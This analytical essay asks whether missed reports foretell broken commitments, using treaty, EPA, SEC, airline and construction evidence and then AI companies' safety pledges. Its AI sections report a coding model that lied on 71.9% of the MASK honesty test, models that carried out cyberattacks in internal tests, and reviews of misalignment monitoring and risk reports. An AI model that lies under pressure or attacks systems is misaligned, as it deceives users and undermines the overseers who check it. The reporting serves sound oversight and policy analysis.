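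There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were all responding to the same threat from Russia, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in both the conventional forces treaty and New START. Counting each of these decisions separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a researcher found ten independent failures, six of them with an earlier lapse, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of failures preceded by a lapse would run from about 26 to 88 percent. If 30 percent of successful commitments also had a lapse, the likelihood ratio could be anything from slightly below 1 to almost 3, so ten cases would not be enough to show that lapses are a bad sign.

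Hindsight can also make a missed report seem more significant than it was. In mid-1987 North Korea's missed deadline looked like the result of a clerical error by the agency, and only later events made it look like a warning sign. Anyone who searches a long record after a failure will usually find an earlier lapse, whether or not it was connected to the failure. If an honest actor has a 10 percent chance of missing each yearly report, and the misses are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one in ten years.

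A lapse and a failure may also share a cause that is already public. The lapse can still predict the failure, but it is useful only to the extent that it improves on a forecast made from what was already known, and it may not improve on it at all. When the United States missed its greenhouse gas inventory in 2025, its president had already rejected the Paris Agreement, and any forecaster would have taken that into account.

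One error works in the opposite direction. If a missed report prompts others to offer help or object, and the commitment then survives, the missed report will look like a false alarm even though the warning worked. A regime that responds well to missed reports will therefore make them look less informative than they are.

### What a proper test would look like

A better study would choose its cases before looking at how they turned out. The researchers would list every party to a set of treaties or pledges on a fixed date, say 1 January 2010, and follow all of them, including the many nobody has written about. They would take one observation per party, per commitment, per year, and check whether a lapse that year was followed by a failure within the next three years.

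The definitions would also have to be fixed in advance. A report might count as late after thirty days and as missing after a year, with incomplete and false reports recorded separately. The main commitment would count as failed only if a listed event occurred, such as notice of withdrawal, a breach confirmed by outside evidence, or a rule change that permitted something previously forbidden. A missed report could not itself count as the failure. One team would score the reports and another the outcomes, and neither would see the other's work until both had finished.

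The researchers would need filing dates or old copies of the reporting tables to know what outsiders could see at the time. A table of Arms Trade Treaty reports compiled today shows that 72 percent of reports for 2023 were filed, but an observer at the 2024 conference saw 57 percent. Anyone who used only today's table would miss many late reports.

Hidden breaches are harder to deal with. A study that ended in 1990 would have scored the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention and filing perfect paperwork. It is safest to study either a commitment whose outcome can be measured without the party's help, as air-monitoring stations measure CFC-11, or a period long enough ago that most secrets have come out.

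The researchers would then make two sets of forecasts. The first would use only what was known apart from the lapse: the party's wealth and staff, its past filing record, how many of its peers missed the same report, and what its leaders were saying about the commitment. The second would add the lapse. They should fit both to the earlier years and test them on the later ones, so that the outcomes being predicted can't influence the fit.

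One common way to compare forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0. Lower scores are better. In the first invented example, a forecaster who gave every commitment a 20 percent chance of failure would score 0.16. One who gave 33 percent after a lapse and 12.5 percent otherwise would score 0.15. Although a lapse doubles the odds of failure, using it improves the forecasts only slightly. With 4 false alarms instead of 24, the second forecaster's score would fall to about 0.10, a much larger improvement.

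The study should also record whether and how anyone responded to each lapse. Comparing lapses that drew help or an objection with those that everyone ignored would give some idea of how many apparent false alarms were warnings that led someone to prevent a failure. The comparison would be imperfect, since governments probably respond most to the lapses that worry them most. Assigning offers of help at random would solve this problem. A treaty secretariat that can't afford to train every member at once could do this fairly by drawing lots for who goes first.

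A study would need about 25 independent failures to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a lapse rate of 60 percent among failures from one of 30 percent among successes, at the usual 5 percent significance level. That means following about 125 commitments if one in five fails, or about a thousand if one in fifty fails, and more still if several parties tend to leave together. Few treaties can provide that many cases, but American environmental regulators have records on many thousands of factories.

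## What do the records of regulated firms show?

US regulators have records on thousands of factories and listed companies, enough to compare those that lapsed with the rest. The results depend on the kind of lapse. Companies that file their annual reports late have more accounting trouble later. Factories that admit a violation have fewer toxic spills afterwards, at least if their records were already clean. In construction, states with fewer reported injuries tend to have more deaths.

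### Factories that reported their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived fines for facilities that report their own violations of environmental rules. Under this program, called the Audit Policy, a facility must tell the agency within 21 days of discovering a violation, correct the problem, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat, including regular internal audits. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

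*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes one EPA inspector who would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed its own mistakes and another who would be more suspicious. The second saw small lapses as a sign of larger ones, reasoning that a facility that makes one mistake "is probably making mistakes in other areas".

Toffel and Short matched each facility that disclosed a violation with facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They did this because earlier research had found that facilities were more likely to disclose after regulators had scrutinised them, which would have made a comparison with all other facilities misleading. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed a violation. The researchers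 followed each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, and compared the change among disclosers with the change among their matches.

Toffel and Short measured environmental performance by counting toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Only facilities that handled large enough quantities of toxic chemicals had to report these releases, and before the disclosure those facilities averaged 1.7 a year. Toffel and Short also counted inspections, and repeated both comparisons separately for facilities with clean and poor records. A clean record meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

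| Disclosers, compared with their matches | Toxic releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Poor record | 7% fewer, possibly by chance | No detectable change |

The difference between facilities with clean and poor records is less certain for releases than for inspections. A difference in releases this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold, so facilities with poor records may also have improved a little.

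Matching also cannot account for every difference between facilities. A new plant manager might have both disclosed an old violation and repaired the tanks, in which case the disclosure would be a good sign but not the cause of the improvement. Another weakness is that the facilities reported their own releases. But companies that had just begun regular audits would probably notice more spills, so self-reporting is more likely to have hidden an improvement than to have created the appearance of one.

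*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the version published three years later, found that firms that disclosed violations also complied better with the law. A fall in recorded violations would be weak evidence of this by itself, because inspectors who visit less often have fewer chances to find any. The count of toxic releases does not depend on how often inspectors visit.

Many of the disclosed violations were probably missed paperwork. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. The companies that used the policy were more likely to be large, and they mostly disclosed violations of reporting rules rather than illegal emissions or permit breaches. So a reporting lapse may predict better conduct if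 the company finds and admits it, even if the same lapse would be a bad sign when a regulator discovers it.

According to Toffel and Short, disclosure is a useful signal because a company that discloses admits breaking the law and invites attention to the rest of its operations, which a company with more to hide should be reluctant to do. Joining a voluntary scheme usually requires very little of a company, and most of the earlier studies they reviewed found that participants performed no better for having joined, and some performed worse. These findings are consistent with the worry that companies use promises and reports as a substitute for restraint, though they don't prove that any company avoided a stricter rule by joining.

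### Why inspection matters to the result

Regulators could inspect the firms that made disclosures in these studies. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor past records were less likely to keep it.

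Other research confirms that scrutiny changes conduct. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that factories cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) studied a monthly internal EPA list that became partly public in late 2011. After a facility first appeared on the list, the probability that it was in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The disclosers in the 2008 study reduced their toxic releases even though inspectors were visiting them less, so extra inspections cannot explain the improvement.

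It is less clear whether scrutiny encourages companies to report their own violations in the first place. The research that led Toffel and Short to match their facilities suggests that it does, but *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. The research behind the matching compared disclosers with facilities in general, whereas the paper compared them with companies that regulators had already caught. Those companies had probably also received plenty of scrutiny, which could hide a real effect.

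### Late annual reports

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by a fixed date. A company that cannot meet the deadline files a short notice, Form 12b-25 or Form NT, explaining why, and gets fifteen more days. These filings provide the closest large test of whether a missed deadline predicts something worse, because thousands of companies have the same duty, the date of every filing is public, and serious accounting failures often come to light later.

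One such failure is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. In *Late for a very important date*, Cao, Chen and Higgs (2016) studied the quality of financial statements at companies that filed late. Cao wrote in Lawyer Monthly that companies that requested an extension had more restatements and SEC enforcement actions afterwards. He considered a delay most worrying when the company blamed accounting or auditing problems.

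Late filing is also associated with weak internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to assess these controls and disclose any serious flaw, known as a material weakness. In *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and Sox Section 404 Affect the Timeliness*, Impink and colleagues examined 1,178 companies that reported a material weakness in 2004–2006 and found that 600 (51 percent) had filed their annual reports late. They also report that section 404 did not delay companies with effective controls, and that shorter deadlines for larger companies did not lead to more late filing. Time pressure was therefore not the main reason for lateness.

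As with the treaties, the value of lateness as a warning depends on how often reliable parties are late. Suppose that 1,000 companies have weak controls and 9,000 have sound ones, and that half of the weak companies file late. If 5 percent of the sound companies also file late, there are 500 weak late filers and 450 sound ones, so a late filer has a 53 percent chance of having weak controls. If 20 percent of the sound companies file late, that chance drops to 22 percent, even though half of the weak companies still file late.

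Filing an annual report late also has serious consequences. A company that misses the extended deadline loses access to a quick method of issuing new securities for at least a year, and an exchange may eventually remove its shares. Few managers would accept these consequences out of indifference. Audited accounts take months to prepare, and most late filers probably could not finish on time. These studies are therefore good evidence for the common-cause explanation, in which one underlying problem disrupts both the report and the accounts. They are much weaker evidence that a company that neglects an easy report is unwilling to keep a harder promise.

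Filing a Form 8-K is closer to a small duty. Companies use the form to announce major events, such as the departure of a chief executive, usually within four business days. Holder, Karim and colleagues (2016) analysed 118,863 of these filings and found that companies with material weaknesses in their internal controls filed less promptly and complied less well with the deadlines. Because the report is short, lack of time is a less convincing excuse for filing late. But the study shows only that late reports and weak controls occur at the same companies, not that the late reports came first. A disorganised finance department could cause both.

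### The reason given for the delay

A late-filing notice takes little effort, and companies sometimes leave out the most important fact. In April 2021 the SEC settled charges against eight companies that had not mentioned a pending restatement or correction in their notices, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Eight Companies and Signals Need for Better Disclosures* (2021).

According to Cooley's *SEC charges eight companies for deficient Forms 12b-25*, the SEC's staff found the violations by using data analysis to look for notices that were soon followed by restatement announcements. This method was sensible for enforcement, but because it selected cases by their outcome, it does not show how many companies file vague notices and then publish sound accounts.

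Investors pay attention to the reason for a delay. Impink and colleagues found that when a company attributed the delay to a material weakness in its notice of late filing, its shares fell by an average of 1.35 percent after adjusting for market movements. Reactions were also worse when management gave no meaningful explanation, apparently because investors assume that a company with a harmless excuse would have offered it.

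The pandemic partly tested whether the cause of a delay matters. In 2020, the SEC gave companies a one-time 45-day extension. *It's not Done until It's Done* used audits completed before the national emergency as a comparison group and found that late filing rose significantly during the pandemic. Audit quality fell only when the auditor had not caused the delay. Auditors who needed more time to finish the job properly could therefore report late without a loss of quality.

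Brooks points out in *The timeliness of 10‐K filings, financial performance, and stock returns* that late filers are not a random sample and differ from companies that file around the deadline. This is a weakness in all the research on late filing. If late filers are smaller and less profitable, for example, an analyst might have expected accounting trouble before any deadline passed.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

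In two industries, lower counts of reported incidents were associated with a higher risk of death. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the major US airlines' rates of nonfatal incidents and accidents with their passengers' risk of death between January 1990 and March 1996.

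They measured risk as the chance that a passenger who picked one of an airline's flights at random would die on it:

*Q* = *V* / *N*

where *N* is the number of flights and *V* adds up the proportion of passengers killed on each. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to *V*, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. The measure therefore doesn't change with the number of seats that happened to be occupied, and it gives an airline credit for passengers who survive.

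They then calculated the correlation between each airline's *Q* and its rate of nonfatal events. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a positive one would mean that airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have a higher risk of death. The correlations were all negative, at −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, a category that excluded turbulence and minor mishaps at the gate.

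These figures cover too few airlines to show that having more accidents makes an airline safer. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.63 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. Fatal crashes were also so rare that each airline's *Q* depended heavily on luck. USAir's risk was about five times that of the other large national airlines in 1987–1996, but about one-fifth of theirs in the previous decade. Almost no indicator could have reliably predicted an outcome that reversed like this. The safest reading is that counts of nonfatal events were useless for ranking these airlines.

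Underreporting doesn't explain the pattern well either. An airline can leave a minor incident out of its reports much more easily than a serious accident, which involves badly injured people or a damaged aircraft. If careless airlines were hiding events, the correlation should have been most negative for incidents and moved towards positive as the events became more serious. But Barnett (1997) had already noted in *Up Where We Belong?*, using the same figures, that the indicator became worse as he removed the minor events.

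Reports can also become more frequent as safety improves. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on US domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

### Construction workers who did not report injuries

The evidence that missing reports conceal danger is stronger in construction. In *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa*, Mendeloff and Burns (2013) used federal statistics to compare American states in 2003–2005 and 2006–2008. States with low rates of nonfatal injury among construction workers tended to have high death rates. ISHN's *Construction fatality report yields surprising results* lists Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee as the clearest examples. In 1998, Saloniemi and Oksanen had reported a similar inverse relationship in Finnish construction.

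Employers can rarely hide a death, but a worker may not report a sprained back. According to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), states with few injuries and many deaths tended to have lower wages, weaker unions and less generous compensation for injured workers. States with many injuries and few deaths carried out more inspections. CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* points to the waiting period before compensation begins. A worker who would have to wait seven days has less reason to report an injury or take time off, so employers and regulators lose information about where the dangers are.

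Mendeloff acknowledged the objection that deaths and minor injuries often have different causes. That would explain a lack of correlation between the two rates, but not why one was high where the other was low. A better objection is that the study compared states rather than companies. Poorer states may have both more dangerous building sites and fewer incentives to report injuries, so the study doesn't show that the company with the fewest reported injuries within a state is the most dangerous.

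A change in reporting can easily affect the official incident count more than a change in safety does, because the count is the true number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year and its staff report 80 percent of them. The next year it has 125 incidents, but managers have begun to blame those who speak up, and staff report only 40 percent. The official count drops from 80 to 50, although the company has become more dangerous. Managers also hear about fewer mistakes, so the company will learn less from them.

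Fewer reports can mean fewer incidents, but then events that are hard to hide should fall too. If minor reports halve while deaths, large spills or accidents that outsiders can see continue at the old rate, staff have probably stopped reporting. Similarly, reports are likely to rise after a company makes reporting easier, even if nothing has become less safe.

### What carries over to AI companies

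These results are averages over many firms, and an effect that is clear in a large sample may not be visible in one company. Over five years, a typical facility in the 2008 study would have about 8.5 toxic releases without disclosing and 6.8 after disclosing. Chance could easily move a single facility's count by three in either direction. An observer with data on only a few AI companies cannot estimate such effects from that data, and can only infer their likely direction from these studies where the circumstances are similar enough.

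How closely late AI reports resemble late securities filings depends on why they are late. A listed company's accounts are late for much the same reasons that they turn out to be wrong, because both depend on the same records and staff. A model card's lateness is linked in this way to the main commitment only if the company has yet to finish its safety tests or decide what to say about the results. A delay in editing doesn't help predict whether the company will keep its other promises. Listed companies must explain why a report is late, and the SEC can punish a misleading explanation. An AI company under a voluntary pledge doesn't have to explain, so outsiders often have to guess. The largest AI companies can afford to finish their paperwork, so if they are late, the more likely cause is that they gave it low priority, which the securities studies barely test.

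A lack of incident reports is harder to interpret than late reports. Construction researchers could compare injury reports with deaths, but AI has no equally reliable count of serious harm. A company that reports no incidents may be running safe systems, failing to look for problems or not disclosing them. One that monitors its models closely will find more to report, so ranking companies by incident count could place it below a careless competitor.

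A lapse that a company discloses should be read in the opposite way to one that outsiders uncover. Anthropic's admission in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late resembles a disclosure to the EPA more than a missing annual report. The evidence from American factories suggests that the admission should reduce suspicion slightly, or at least not increase it. But the factories that clearly improved had clean records that government inspectors had checked, and they risked legal trouble by coming forward. AI companies under voluntary pledges have had no such inspectors and faced no fines, so both their clean records and their admissions are weaker evidence. A tally that treats a late model card, a year without incident reports and a voluntary admission alike, whether it counts each as a lapse or ignores them all, will fail to separate signs of trouble from signs of care.

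## Did AI companies miss paperwork before weakening their safety commitments?

In 2025 xAI, Google and OpenAI each published a safety document late or not at all, and within a year critics accused each of them of breaking a larger promise. Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late in 2024 and gave up its central commitment in 2026. Only xAI's record is reasonably good evidence that such lapses give early warning of broken commitments. Google may not have broken its larger promise, OpenAI loosened its rules only a day after its lapse, and Anthropic's reasons for giving up its commitment had little to do with the late tests.

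### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for severe dangers, protect the models' weights from theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety test results of their significant new models.

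The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September text compared each new model with the company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a slightly weaker model without having to report on it. Google and OpenAI each later defended a missing document by arguing about what kind of model they had released.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks and the promise to hold back models that were too risky. xAI signed them, though it had not joined the White House commitments. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. Each company could judge for itself when that exception applied.

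*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off at the end of 2024, scored lowest, with 13%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

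Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing for security reasons scored the same as one that left them unguarded. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, so the scores measure how much companies disclosed better than they measure whether companies kept their commitments.

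Openness scores did not predict which companies would avoid trouble, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the six highest scorers, and by February 2026 all three faced criticism over their safety frameworks. But they attract far more scrutiny than a company such as Salesforce, so their disputes are more likely to become public.

### xAI: a late framework and a broken limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with only a draft. The draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company safety policies and violations of them. xAI had said it would publish a revised version within three months, but May passed without one. The fuller framework appeared in August, six months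 late.

It set an unusually precise rule barring xAI from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to say otherwise. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher considers this a poor excuse, since a model that carries out tasks with little supervision arguably poses a greater risk of escaping human control than a chatbot does. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit. That may mean xAI had begun to take the rule seriously, or that it had trained the model to do well on this particular test.

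Of the four companies, xAI comes closest to a case in which late paperwork gave warning of a failure. It had the resources to write a framework but missed its own deadline, and the breach came six and a half months after the first lapse. xAI was also unusually late compared with its closest rivals, since OpenAI and Google had both published frameworks well before the Seoul deadline. These facts fit the revealed-priority explanation.

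But nobody could have predicted from the framework's lateness that xAI would break the MASK rule, because the rule did not exist until the framework arrived. The delay suggested only that xAI might not take its eventual rules seriously. Anyone who took the framework's arrival in August as a sign of improvement would have been wrong within a week, much like anyone reassured by North Korea's initial report in 1992.

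### Google: two disputes over what counts as a new model

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model when releasing it in March 2025, but later defended the late model card by saying the release was experimental.

A similar dispute arose over Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

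The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google then added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, giving users access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

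The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. Even if Gallagher is right about the model, Google may have kept its main commitment, because the framework required evaluations and Google said it had carried them out. If it did, it only failed to publish the results promptly, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The late model card of March 2025 was therefore a fair sign that Google would again release a model before its documentation was ready. It was a false alarm, for at least the first eleven months, if read as a warning that Google would release a dangerous model without safeguards.

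### OpenAI: a pledge without a report

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It did not promise to report how much the team received.

The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received the share it was promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but gave no figures.

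The pledge's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence because three of the four years remained, but the team that was meant to use the computing power no longer existed. No reports were due, so outsiders could not have noticed a missed one. OpenAI presumably tracks how its teams use its chips, so publishing one number a year would have taken little work and could have revealed a shortfall before the team's leaders resigned.

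OpenAI's best-known reporting lapse came on 14 April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model. The White House commitments partly supported this argument, because they did not cover models weaker than those already available.

The next day, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. This still counts as a weakening because the old framework had not permitted such adjustments. One day was too little warning to be useful to outsiders, and OpenAI must have drafted the change before it released GPT-4.1.

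The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was more serious. The model was the first that OpenAI rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

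OpenAI said in its defence that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, an ability it said it could not yet measure reliably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before the release, though California law by then required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

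OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card almost ten months before this dispute, but the two cases have little in common. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was too weak to need a report. In the later dispute, it had published a detailed report on a model it considered dangerous, and critics found the problem by reading that report.

### Anthropic: late tests and looser rules

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it admitted other problems besides the three-day delay in testing. It had replaced the tasks it used to test whether models could act on their own without first formally amending the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to leave the safety margin the policy specified.

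Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had allowed its staff to run better tests. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

The longer interval between tests, six months instead of three, followed from the first lesson. The same revision contained a more important retreat, which a reader of the October announcement who focused on the three days would have missed. The original policy had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

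The next weakening was also easy to overlook. Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, required stronger protection against the theft of model weights, but a footnote said that Anthropic did not have to be able to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, with or without a state behind them, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

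Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. From his account, the amendment looks like an attempt to set a target that the company could reach. The amendment still weakened the standard, because the new text allowed Anthropic to leave its models open to attackers whom the old text had covered.

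Anthropic kept at least one demanding ASL-3 rule, which required filters to stop people from using its models to develop chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says that the company built stronger filters than it would have without the policy, and that this took work from many departments.

These episodes seem to have been a better warning sign than the three-day delay. Anthropic's published documents showed that it had twice changed a rule after finding it difficult to meet, and that it had said in October 2024 that it wanted more flexibility.

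### Anthropic: the end of the pause commitment

Two weeks before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it reported that it could still rule out one of its danger thresholds, but that this was getting harder. The threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

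In its statement of 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said this judgement had become more subjective than it would like, as it had also noted for the previous model, Opus 4.5. It also published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developers, as it had promised for models more capable than Opus 4.5.

The new policy of 24 February removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that it no longer required an affirmative case at any threshold, but recommended that all developers make a strong argument for safety. Protecting model weights against theft by governments also became a recommendation to the whole industry. The old policy set strong future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if its rivals did not match them,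 while the new one sets weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and a regular Risk Report covering its released models and its most dangerous internal ones. This is the clearest case of an AI company replacing a limit with reports. But the reports went beyond earlier paperwork, because Anthropic had to assess the overall risk in them and explain why it was going ahead.

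Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old promise had damaged its risk assessments. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, and he wanted to remove that pressure, though he does not think the company reached unreasonable conclusions. He expects honest reports to be easier to write when their conclusions do not carry an excessive penalty for the company.

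He also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. There may be a long period when nobody can either show that AI models are safe or convince governments that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity. He would have designed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat it as a binding promise.

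Williams and Freund accept much of this. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly. But they argue that it could have made more promises within its own control, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or a board vote before releasing its most capable models. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

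Critics give Anthropic less credit for its candour. Gallagher points out that Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's safety law shortly before the law took effect. Unlike Anthropic's more detailed voluntary policy, the framework was legally enforceable, but it was vague. It defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

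Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, raised the same points in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for the California law and its strict filters against biological weapons. These are good evidence that the company still cares about safety, but they do not restore the promise it removed.

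The defenders' best point is that the old promise may already have meant almost nothing. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would pause for long. If they are right, the February 2026 rewrite only revealed that the commitment had already failed.

### A report that arrived on time

Anthropic kept its new promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first with the new policy in February and the second on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the second report was 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models with access to important systems from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks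 during internal tests.

Anthropic also disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its first Risk Report while the filters were still off, so outsiders could not have detected the problem from its punctual reporting.

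The admission gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that the new reports would be franker. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. But he objects that the company narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons. It now considers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, and he worries that it overlooks other routes to the same harm. Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was concerned about. This possible weakening came in May 2026, while Anthropic's reports were on schedule.

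METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed misalignment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

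This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but did neither.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report on the danger that AI might greatly speed up its own development, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In a later report, Anthropic said, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached its threshold for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

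METR had much more access for the November review, but the public saw little of what it found. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Readers therefore could not check METR's conclusions.

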